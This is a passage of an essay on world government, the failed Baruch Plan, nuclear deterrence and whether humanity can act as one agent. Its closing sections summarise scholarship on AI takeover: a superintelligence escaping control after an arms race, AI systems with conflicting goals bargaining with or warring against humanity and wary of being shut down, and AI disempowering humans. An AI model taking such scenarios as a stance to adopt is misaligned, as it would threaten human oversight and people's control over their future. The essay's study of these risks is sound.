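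Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) that lasting peace between countries would need a world state, because peace within a country depends on a state. But a state survives only if its people will support it even against the smaller groups they belong to. Hardly anyone would support a world state against their own nation, so it couldn't last. A conqueror might impose one, but would need millions of loyal soldiers and police to hold down everyone else. He called such a state "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay". Deudney describes Morgenthau's position as tragic, because it implies that a world state is necessary but impossible until people feel about the world roughly as they now feel about their nations.

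Morgenthau may have been too strict in holding that loyalty must come before government. Governments have often built loyalty through schools, armies and elections, as in modern India, with its hundreds of languages. But Indians had campaigned together against British rule for decades before independence, and humanity has no foreign ruler to unite against.

### The Baruch Plan

For about a year, governments discussed international control of atomic energy, which looked like the first part of a world authority. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for it in November 1945, and the United Nations set up a commission to design it in January 1946. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* because such episodes are so rare.

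The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of consultants whose leading member was the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants didn't believe that inspection alone could work. A uranium plant can make material for a power station or a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess which its owners intended. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Anyone else who operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

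President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a rich financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" and changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gave the Authority these powers:

- It would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the others.
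- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under its control.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, since it might otherwise fail to recognise a secret bomb project.
- Its staff would have free access to the places they needed to inspect.

Baruch's version left more of the mining and refining to private companies than Oppenheimer's group had wanted. His biggest change was to have governments agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would keep their veto over other measures but not over these penalties. Baruch thought a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

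The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

On 19 June several countries, including Britain, China and Brazil, announced their support, as the Soviet press reported in a dispatch that the American ambassador, Smith (1946), sent to the Secretary of State. At the same meeting the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed the order of events:

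| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the Authority and survey uranium, including Soviet uranium | Ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
| **Existing bombs** | The United States gives them up once control is working | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Checking** | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects the others | A committee under the Security Council looks for ways to make countries comply |
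| **Punishment** | Governments fix penalties in advance, and no country can veto them | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Gromyko wanted to discuss enforcement only after the ban was in effect, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Department of Energy history. He later rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that neither side "budged an inch" in the following six months. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan failed because it couldn't work without the Soviet Union.

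### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. One cause was that the American plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits first, after which the United States could have abandoned the plan and kept both the information and its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of Soviet scientific progress and of Soviet uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. The Soviet plan instead required the United States to disarm within months and then trust that nobody else was building a bomb.

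Splitting the bargain into smaller steps, as arms negotiators later did, would have helped only to a limited extent. The United States had bombs and the Soviet Union had none, so they had nothing equal to exchange.

Inspection created a second difficulty that goodwill alone would not have solved. A survey of the Soviet Union thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed targets for their bombers. Stalin, who ran a closed police state, had other reasons to keep foreigners out. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

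The veto mattered less than the argument over it suggests. Several American critics, Wallace among them, correctly pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, with or without a vote. Their point shows how far the Authority was from being a world government. It would have owned mines and reactors, but it would have had no army able to coerce a great power. Abolishing the veto would have made it legal to punish the Soviet Union, but doing so would have been just as dangerous.

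Neither government wanted control enough to take these risks. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years. News of Soviet atomic spying had made it "political suicide" for Truman to consider a scheme that relied on trusting Moscow, according to a Times Higher Education review of *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, and how Molotov sent him a four-point proposal in October 1946 that linked the talks to wider disarmament. But the two men did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Forty years later, Gromyko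 said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think success would have required a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. They rely largely on historians, who have written much more about the American side than the Soviet one, so their judgement about the Soviet side is less certain.

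The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It and the United States had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a 2026 essay, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much weaker substitute for the Authority Baruch had proposed.

Some Americans had wanted to impose control by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would drop atomic bombs on its atomic plants. Carrying out the threat would have meant starting the kind of war that a world authority was meant to prevent. Truman's government never issued such an ultimatum, partly because the public was tired of war and Soviet troops could have overrun much of Europe in response.

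### How the weapons stayed

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Matthew Rendall argues that by the time people generally agreed that nuclear weapons might end civilisation, governments had built armies, alliances and careers around them. "Macrosecuritisation" means treating something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures, which governments failed to do in 1946. Rendall considers this failure an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before people agree on how dangerous it is.

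His second argument explains why later generations haven't got rid of the weapons either. Many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars but would make a war far worse if deterrence failed. In a summary of the article, Rendall writes that each generation gets most of the benefit and passes most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year. A leader who serves for eight years faces a 4 per cent chance of one while in office. Over a century the chance is 39 per cent, and over a thousand years it is more than 99 per cent. Each leader can sensibly leave the matter to a successor, who can reason the same way, and this can continue until the war comes.

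Surveys fit this account reasonably well. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet few list it among their country's main problems. They see it as distant and beyond their influence. Pugwash's *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026) likewise says that the public hardly discusses nuclear risks, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired.

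Defenders of deterrence can answer that it has worked since 1949. But if the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one so far, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. Deudney adds that historians now think the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to war than people had realised.

Rendall's conclusion that nuclear weapons will eventually be used depends on the yearly risk staying well above zero. If the risk started at 0.5 per cent and halved every 25 years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 17 per cent. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep lowering the risk, but it doesn't show that only a world ruler could do so.

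### Wendt's five stages

Alexander Wendt, who had argued that anarchy is what states make of it, came to think that it would eventually end. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) he described two forces that push in that direction. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will fight if they don't get this recognition. Anarchy also drives states to develop more destructive weapons, which makes the fighting harder to bear. He thought these forces would carry the world through five stages, each unstable in a way that leads to the next:

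1. In a *system of states*, no state accepts another's right to exist. The weak disappear, and the survivors learn that it is safer to recognise one another.
2. In a *society of states*, they respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, ordinary people suffer more from these wars and object to them.
3. In a *world society*, states have to settle their disputes peacefully. But nobody has to help the victim if one of them attacks anyway.
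4. Under *collective security*, all members defend any member that is attacked. But each can still change its mind, so small states depend on the goodwill of large ones.
5. In a *world state*, members can no longer opt out. A common procedure makes binding decisions about the use of force.

In the last stage, countries could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as the armies enforced common decisions. Wendt guessed that reaching this stage might take one or two centuries.

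Recent history illustrates the weakness of the fourth stage. The Security Council authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait after Iraq annexed it in 1990, but Russia vetoed the Council's response to its own invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Such an unstable arrangement can fall back as well as move forward. Wendt allowed for setbacks and thought the same pressures would restart the process each time, but this assumes that no setback is final, and a nuclear war might be. The desire for recognition also breaks up political units. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonised peoples wanted states of their own.

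If weapons become so terrible that great powers stop fighting, the pressure to leave anarchy may weaken too, so Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable is too strong. Even if he were right, humanity would gain unified control in an odd way, because a world state would emerge sooner or later whether or not anyone set out to build one.

### Bostrom's singleton and the urn of inventions

A world state is only one way to end anarchy. Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), he says this agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its territory, such as taxes. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a dictator or a superintelligent machine. A moral code could also qualify if everybody shared it and it included effective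 means of enforcement. Calling something a singleton doesn't imply that it would be good or bad.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why humanity might need something like a world authority. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, no physicist in 1930 could have ruled out that anyone would be able to make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If that had been possible, cities could hardly have survived.

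His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop small groups or individuals from doing something that most people strongly oppose.
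- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It can't reliably solve serious collective action problems between states.
- People have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The first two features make different technologies dangerous. Bombs that were easy to make would be a policing problem, because one murderous person could destroy a city. If one person in a million wanted to do so, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. A weapon that gave an advantage to whichever great power struck first would be a governance problem, because each side would have reason to strike before the other did, even if nobody was murderous.

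Bostrom imagines a system of sufficient policing in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials watch with the help of AI. He offers this as a possibility, not a recommendation, and says that such a system could help a tyrant. He also doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. If it does, each state might in principle do its own policing, but every state would have to do it well, and the others would need some way to deal with one that refused. On this argument, the world would still need global governance, though not necessarily one government for all purposes.

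### What a world ruler might do

Waltz thought that trying to create a world government could start a war. The stronger the centre grew, the more states would gain by controlling it, or lose if a rival did. He wrote in 1979 that the prospect of world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". He also pointed out that having a government doesn't guarantee peace. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps twenty million people, far more than any war between states in the same century.

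The examples show that hierarchy can be as violent as anarchy, but not that it usually is, since most citizens of stable states are in no danger from civil war. Waltz's objection is strongest against a world government that tries to rule before people accept it, which is also what Morgenthau feared.

The economist Bryan Caplan worries more about a world government that works. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) he asks why totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, have not lasted. He thinks they mostly changed because new leaders, such as Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, could see that freer countries were richer and lost faith in the system. A world dictatorship would have no richer neighbours to be compared with, and nobody could flee from it or invade it. Better surveillance could help it find dissidents, and longer lives could postpone the problem of succession.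 Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He also suggested that this might be worse than extinction, so people who build a world government to avoid extinction could be replacing one risk with a worse one.

The figure is only a guess, and not all of the worst totalitarian rulers lost faith. The Allies destroyed Hitler's regime from outside, which makes the lack of outsiders under a world authority look more dangerous.

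Even a decent world government would have no rivals to expose its mistakes. In 1948 the Soviet government banned mainstream genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, who thought that crops could pass on characteristics they acquired from their surroundings. Biologists elsewhere kept working, and by 1953 they had found the structure of DNA. By the mid-1960s Lysenko's failure was so plain that the Soviet government abandoned him. If his patrons had governed the whole world, fewer people would have been free to prove him wrong, and the evidence might have taken much longer to appear.

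### Divided powers and narrow authority

Supporters of a world authority have two main replies. One is to divide its powers among a parliament, courts and member states, as federal constitutions do. The other is to limit it to a single danger. An agency that controlled only nuclear material would have no power over genetics, so countries could still learn from one another's mistakes there and in almost every other field.

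A narrow authority would be less frightening, but it may not stay narrow. The US federal government spent roughly 2 or 3 per cent of national output in ordinary years before the First World War and spends more than 20 per cent now. Americans voted for most of that growth, and few would call the result a tyranny, but the constitution's limits turned out to be flexible. Limits on a body holding the world's only nuclear weapons would be harder to enforce from outside. Deudney reports that the early supporters of a world state proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on.

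Deudney thinks advocates of a world state were wrong to design a powerful state first and then look for ways to control it. Realists often compare states to billiard balls that knock against each other. Deudney says nuclear weapons have turned the balls into eggs, and that the remedy is an egg carton rather than a bigger ball. He proposes a union of states that would have no ruler and would forbid all its members from keeping nuclear weapons ready for use. Its central bodies would have almost no armed force.

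Its members would begin with a complete inventory of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which he says would fill roughly one school gymnasium. They would dismantle their weapons and keep only the means to rebuild them. Those would be held at isolated, heavily defended sites, built to the same design in every member state, where all the members could watch one another. A government that wanted to use a nuclear weapon would first have to build it. States would also change their constitutions so that several officials had to agree before a nuclear weapon was used, and courts could hold leaders personally responsible for breaking the rules. Open laboratories, an old proposal of Niels Bohr's, would help members notice new weapons early. States could leave the union, which would make it harder to turn into a tyranny but also more likely to break up.

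In the repeated arms race, restraint lasts if cheats gain little before the others notice and respond. Deudney's design is meant to keep that gain small. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) that in any crisis, disarmed states would hurry to rebuild their weapons, and the first to succeed might be tempted to strike. Identical, well-defended sites would reduce the advantage of finishing first but not remove it. Deudney's plan also still faces the inspection problem that defeated Baruch's. Its advantage is that it treats members alike from the day the weapons are gone, whereas Baruch's first stages would have left one country armed and the other exposed.

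In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) makes the less demanding proposal that the great powers return to "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of at one another's expense. Either proposal would need years of patience from governments that can't currently agree to count their missiles. But neither requires Morgenthau's world community, and partial success would still be useful.

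### Superintelligence and the end of balance

Deudney's carton requires several states, none so strong that the others can't restrain it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss how AI could break this condition. A state that built superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage over the others and turn anarchy into hierarchy. If it then lost control of the system, the system could end up at the top of that hierarchy. They also warn that the race could cause a war or be won by a rival, so a government that races in order to rule might end up with less power than it started with.

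They admit that this is very hard to predict. Rivals might steal the technology or find ways to protect their nuclear forces. The paper quotes an essay by Deudney and Devanshu Singh, *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which says that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Deudney and Singh look for an answer in the republican tradition of restraining power. If they are right about what such a system could do, the restraints would have to be in place before anyone built it, because no equal power could check it afterwards. A world ruler could then emerge without any of the consent Kant hoped for or the five stages Wendt described.

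### Whose control it would be

Suppose one government wins such a race and rules the world well. It has unified control by definition, and because its officials are human, people still have causal control. But if everyone else would have chosen a different future and their preference has no effect, the government's control isn't humanity's in any sense that would reassure them. Assadi acknowledges something similar when he lists world government among the conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future and says it would allow choice "by leaders".

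An elected world parliament would be better, though elections alone would not make it so. India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, and citizens of small countries might lose every important vote. Federations usually give smaller members extra weight and leave many decisions to them. Each concession moves the arrangement away from a single ruler and back towards a bargain among many parties.

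A body limited to one danger could come closest to joint control. Suppose that states created Baruch's Authority by agreement and could change its instructions and replace its directors. The Authority would run the uranium plants, but it would run them as its members had decided together. It would resemble the enforcer whom Ostrom's herders might hire to hold them to a limit they had chosen.

An enforcer strong enough to stop every member is also strong enough to ignore them. Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and an angry population may be such a threat. People could still control a singleton democratically if the highest authority were a procedure, such as a constitution with regular elections, because they could remove everyone in office without threatening it. But somebody has to make officials leave when they lose. In existing democracies, soldiers, judges and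 protesters do this, sometimes with help from abroad. Under a world government they could still do it, but there would be no foreign countries to help them.

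## Whether humanity can be an agent, and whether control requires one

A world authority could act for humanity only if humanity were something one can act for. France can sign a treaty, break it and take the blame. It is much less clear that eight billion people can do any of this together, or that they would need to in order to control their future.

### Hobbes on crowds and their spokesmen

Hobbes took up the problem in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan*. He thought that a crowd is naturally many people, and becomes a single person only when one man or one assembly represents it with the consent of everyone in it. The members needn't agree about anything else, because the unity belongs to the representative, not to them. They are responsible for what the representative does within the authority they gave, as if they had done it themselves, but someone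 who falsely claims that authority binds only himself.

In 1969 American astronauts left a plaque on the moon that said they "came in peace for all mankind." Humanity had not authorized them to speak for it, so on Hobbes's account they spoke for the United States at most.

Hobbes does allow representation of people and things that can't authorise anyone. A guardian can act for a child, and an overseer can act for a bridge. But he thinks such arrangements exist only under a government, because someone with authority has to appoint the representative. Humanity has no common government, so nobody can speak for it, or for people not yet born, in this way. It could become one person only if every human being agreed to a common representative. Taken literally, this test would also prevent France from counting as one person, because no real state has had the consent of everyone in it.

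### Diderot, Rousseau and Schmitt on the human race

The French philosopher Denis Diderot thought humanity could have a will without a representative. His 1755 article on natural rights, excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Diderot argues that the laws must be based upon natural rights*, describes a general will of the species that anyone can consult by setting passion aside and reasoning about what people can fairly demand of one another. He called a man who listens only to his own particular will "the enemy of the human race".

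Diderot's general will is more a standard of justice than a decision. Someone can work out that theft is wrong without anybody having met or voted. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) points out that although Diderot's will is general, he never shows that anyone wills it. People may be able to learn from it what humanity ought to do, but it doesn't make them do it.

Rousseau at first agreed with his friend Diderot, and in 1755 he described the world as a "large town" with a general will of its own. He rejected the idea within a few years, in an early draft of *The Social Contract* known as the Geneva Manuscript. According to *Rousseau and Diderot* (Spector 2019), he did so because he thought the human race was only a collection of individuals. To have one will, it would need something like a common self, which people acquire by belonging to a particular political community.

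He also thought that knowing what is fair does not give anyone a sufficient reason to do it. He imagined an independent man who would gladly follow the rules if he could be sure that everyone else would follow them in dealing with him. Without that assurance, following them would only expose him to stronger men. Spector notes that relations between states illustrate the same logic. Much the same logic leads two states to arm when both would rather not.

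Rousseau's first argument shows that humanity isn't naturally an agent, but it doesn't rule out people making it into one. The people of France were also a collection of individuals, many of whom couldn't understand each other's speech, until their governments built up a common loyalty. Rousseau also raised a further difficulty for anyone who wants to do the same for humanity, which is that people learn to recognise a common good by living under common laws, so they can't rely on that ability to create the first such laws.

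The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, denied that humanity was a political group. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that a group is political only if it can decide for itself who its enemies are and can fight them. In Bismarck's Germany, the churches and trade unions could not have stopped a war that the government wanted, so the state was the decisive group. Kumankov (2015) quotes his conclusion that humanity can't wage war "because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet". In Schmitt's view, a government that claims to fight for humanity is using the word to exclude its opponent from humanity.

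Schmitt ties politics too closely to killing, since governments eradicated smallpox together without a human enemy. But it is still useful to ask who would decide in a crisis. Hostile AI could in principle become the enemy on this planet that humanity has so far lacked. A shared enemy would not by itself produce a joint decision, because governments would have to agree that the AI was an enemy, and some might be counting on it as an ally. Schmitt also thought that whoever protects a people ends up deciding who its enemies are, so if one state led the defence, it would probably decide for the others as well.

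### Why voting doesn't make a group an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a test of agency that has less to do with war. On their account, an agent has a picture of how things are, aims for how they should be, and the ability to act on that picture to achieve those aims. Their simplest example is a small robot that detects when a cylinder on a table has fallen over and stands it up again. Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness, so a company can have it. A board can form a view of the market, set a target, and have the company's staff pursue it for years, even as the directors change.

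A group that wants to do this needs views that fit together, and majority voting doesn't guarantee them. Suppose three states agree to impose sanctions on a country if, and only if, it has broken a treaty and sanctions would make it stop. They vote on each question:

| | Has it broken the treaty? | Would sanctions work? | Impose sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **State B** | Yes | No | No |
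| **State C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each state's views are consistent, but by majority vote they together hold that both conditions for sanctions are met and that they should not impose sanctions. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma, and it needn't be rare. If each state is equally likely to hold any of the four possible pairs of views on the two conditions, majority votes conflict in this way about 9 per cent of the time with three states and about 25 per cent with 193.

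List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of views that members might hold, give all members equal weight, settle every question by the same rule, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements. It could vote only on the conditions and let the conclusion follow, in which case the three states impose sanctions that two of them oppose. If there is a third condition, such as that sanctions must be affordable, and each state rejects a different condition, then every condition passes by two votes to one and the group imposes sanctions that all three members oppose.

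List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's judgements can differ from those of its members. A group stays consistent because its members sometimes accept a result that most of them would have voted against. Companies and courts often manage this, but states that guard their independence find it much harder, since a government that dislikes the result can refuse to comply.

### The General Assembly and the Security Council

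Humanity as a whole has no procedure for reaching a view on anything, so it fails List and Pettit's test at the start. The United Nations comes closest to being a substitute. Its Charter opens with "We the peoples", but according to the end of the preamble, their governments made the agreement.

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can form something like an aim. In 2016 it voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 122 states adopted one the next year. None of the nine nuclear powers has joined. Apart from internal matters such as the UN's budget, the Assembly can do little more than recommend, so it resembles List and Pettit's robot without an arm. It also has no strong reason to keep its views consistent, because different majorities pass different resolutions and few governments have to act on them.

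The Security Council comes closer, because UN members have promised to carry out its decisions and it can authorise war. They have also agreed in the Charter that it acts on their behalf in keeping the peace, which is almost exactly the kind of limited commission Hobbes had in mind. But Hobbes also wrote that an assembly in which every member can block the rest is no representative at all, because it is often, "in cases of the greatest consequence, a mute person". Only five of the Council's fifteen members have a veto, but the most serious cases usually involve one of them.

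The two bodies can also disagree. On 24 February 2025 the Assembly called on Russia to withdraw from Ukraine. The same day the Council called for an end to the war without saying who had started it.

Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, asked in 2001 which institutions can be moral agents, meaning that they can have duties and deserve blame. She required an identity that doesn't depend on exactly who the members are, continuity over time, a conception of itself as a unit, and a structure for making decisions. Most states meet these conditions. Humanity largely meets the first three, since it continues as its members die and others replace them, and many people think of it as a unit. But it has no structure for making decisions, so it can't take on a duty or decide to neglect one.

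Chris Brown, writing the same year, asked whether international society could be a moral agent. International society here is Bull's society of states, which has rules and customs but no office that decides for it. Brown considered whether a few states might act in its name. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 had a fair claim to do this because it had the Security Council's authority. NATO had no such authority when it bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, and Russia, China and India objected. Many people thought the bombing was right, but an action can be right without being the action of everyone it is said to serve.

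### Duties without an agent

Some philosophers think humanity can have obligations even though it isn't an agent. Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), defends obligations that fall on everyone collectively, such as a duty to see that nobody starves. One objection is that only agents can have obligations. Wringe answers that the holder of an obligation need not be the one to whom people address their demands, so humanity might hold the duty while the demands are addressed to individuals.

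A related objection starts from the principle that people are obliged to do only what they can do. If humanity isn't an agent, it seems that it can't do anything, and so can't be obliged to do anything. Wringe (2020) replies that some things are true of people together without being true of any one of them or of a separate entity that they form. Forty students can surround a building without forming an organization, though no single student can surround it alone.

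Lawford-Smith objects that groups such as Wringe's lack features that real collectives have. In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins likewise argues that only a group with a decision-making procedure can have a duty of its own. Without one, she says, duties fall on individuals, who should respond to one another to bring about the result and should sometimes set up a group that can act.

Part of the dispute is about the word "can". In Wringe's sense, humanity can stop burning coal tomorrow because some set of individual actions would add up to stopping. Collins would point out that nobody is in a position to choose that set. Someone could therefore accept Wringe's whole argument and still doubt that humanity has joint control, because people may be unable to find those actions or to rely on each other to carry them out.

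Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, takes a position between them. She distinguishes group agents from groups that aren't agents but whose members can still act together, and she argues that these members can hold duties jointly. An example is five strangers who lift a car off a cyclist. Each can see what needs doing and that the others are ready to help. Eight billion people aren't in that position, but two hundred governments sometimes are, particularly when a few of them can do most of what is needed.

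### Two people in a canoe

The case that control requires an agent rests on the idea that control means keeping the world close to a chosen aim, which someone has to choose. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it corrects any departure from its setting, whereas an open window only affects the temperature. Humanity has chosen no aim, so on this view it controls nothing, however much people affect the world.

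Ana and Ben are in a canoe, each with a paddle and neither able to steer alone. They agree to make for an island. When the wind pushes them off course, both adjust, and they land on the island. If they had agreed on a jetty instead, they would have landed there. They kept to their aim despite the wind, although neither was in charge. If Ana had paddled for the island and Ben for the jetty, they might have landed on a mudbank, which their paddling would have caused but neither of them would have chosen.

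Someone who thinks control needs an agent can reply that Ana and Ben became one when they agreed. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that even two people out for a walk together form a "plural subject". List and Pettit require more than one shared action for a group agent. This disagreement is partly about words. If any working agreement creates an agent, then joint control does need an agent, but a very modest one, which two people can create in a minute and dissolve when they reach the shore. It needs no power over Ana and Ben, only their willingness to keep their word.

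States that control something jointly over a long period may need a way to make their decisions fit together, and those that make separate agreements on separate problems often lack one. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. Meanwhile, governments had included HFCs among the gases that rich countries promised at Kyoto to limit. The switch still helped the climate overall, because the CFCs had been even worse, but the two policies conflicted until governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs as well. Governments had joint control over the ozone layer throughout, but an agent with one set of aims would probably have noticed the conflict sooner, or at least have made someone responsible for fixing it.

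### Voters who never meet

Democracy is a harder test because it involves millions of strangers with different aims. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, British voters removed Winston Churchill's government. Some wanted public health care, others wanted houses, and others blamed the Conservatives for the 1930s. They had no shared plan, but they jointly controlled who governed them, because Churchill would have stayed in office if enough of them had voted differently.

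The voters' control was limited because the parties had written the programmes, as they do in most elections. But control comes in degrees, and people who can dismiss a government have a good deal more of it than people who can't.

The new government created the National Health Service in 1948. Voters could hardly have done this by themselves, because somebody had to draft the law, raise the money and persuade reluctant doctors. Voters acting directly can also make conflicting decisions. In 1978 Californians voted to cap property taxes, which paid for much of the cost of schools. In 1988 they voted to guarantee schools a minimum level of funding, and their legislature had to reconcile the two.

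So the citizens of a democracy can exercise control without being an agent, but they rely on one, the state, to turn their votes into consistent policy. Humanity has no equivalent of the state. Its members can still make agreements like Ana and Ben's when they see a common interest and can tell whether the others are doing their part. Steering many things at once over decades looks much harder without an institution that can weigh one aim against another.

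### Humanity as a party to a bargain

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats humanity as one of two parties in a conflict. The other is a group of AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with human ones, and the ability to reason about what their opponents will do. Goldstein applies the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon developed for states. The parties dispute resources with a total value of 1. Suppose that each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war.

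War can still happen if the two sides disagree about who would win, or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems would be unusually bad between humans and AIs. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and there has never been such a war to learn from. AIs may also keep growing stronger, so humans could expect them to demand better terms later. Once started, a war would be hard to limit, because human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities, but AIs may have no cities for humans to spare in return.

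Goldstein considers the objection that AIs couldn't fight humanity without a government of their own. He replies that they might form one, perhaps by polling each other online and pooling money, and that they could fight without one anyway, as rebels do in civil wars. He doesn't ask the same question about humanity. His answer about war applies to humanity too, since people can resist an attacker without a world government. But it doesn't extend to making peace, because somebody has to accept the terms and make sure everyone on that side keeps them.

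If humanity is a collection of states, both of Goldstein's main causes of war get worse. In the example above, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125 per cent. If the AIs put their chances at 50 per cent, they can strike a deal with people who put humanity's chances at up to 75 per cent. But suppose that nineteen governments out of twenty put humanity's chances at 50 per cent and the other puts them at 80. That government expects 0.64 from fighting, and the AIs won't accept less than 0.4, so the two sides want more than there is to divide. If that government can start a war alone, the other nineteen governments' lower estimates won't prevent it.

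Trust is a problem for AIs as well as for humans. Suppose ten governments each promise not to shut the AIs down, and each is 95 per cent likely to keep its word, independently of the others. The chance that all ten keep it is only about 60 per cent, so AIs would have good reason to question whether anyone could make promises on humanity's behalf.

Some of Goldstein's remedies would make it less accurate to treat humans and AIs as two opposing parties. He suggests giving AIs a strong national identity within existing states, or citizenship in democracies, so that they are less likely to unite against humans. If this worked, future conflicts might be between countries, each with its own AIs. That could well be safer for humanity as a whole, but it would bring back the ordinary problems of international anarchy, and the states would be better armed.

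### Humanity as a holder of power

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) asks what humans would lose if AI systems seized power. He distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to make them do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things. Power to do things needn't come at anyone's expense, since a researcher who cures cancer gains abilities and so do the patients. Humans therefore don't necessarily lose power whenever AIs gain it.

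He describes three ways in which they might. AIs could *dominate* people by exercising illegitimate power over them. They could *incapacitate* people by taking away what they need to build good lives, such as food, shelter and friendship. Or they could *disenfranchise* humanity by taking away whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation.

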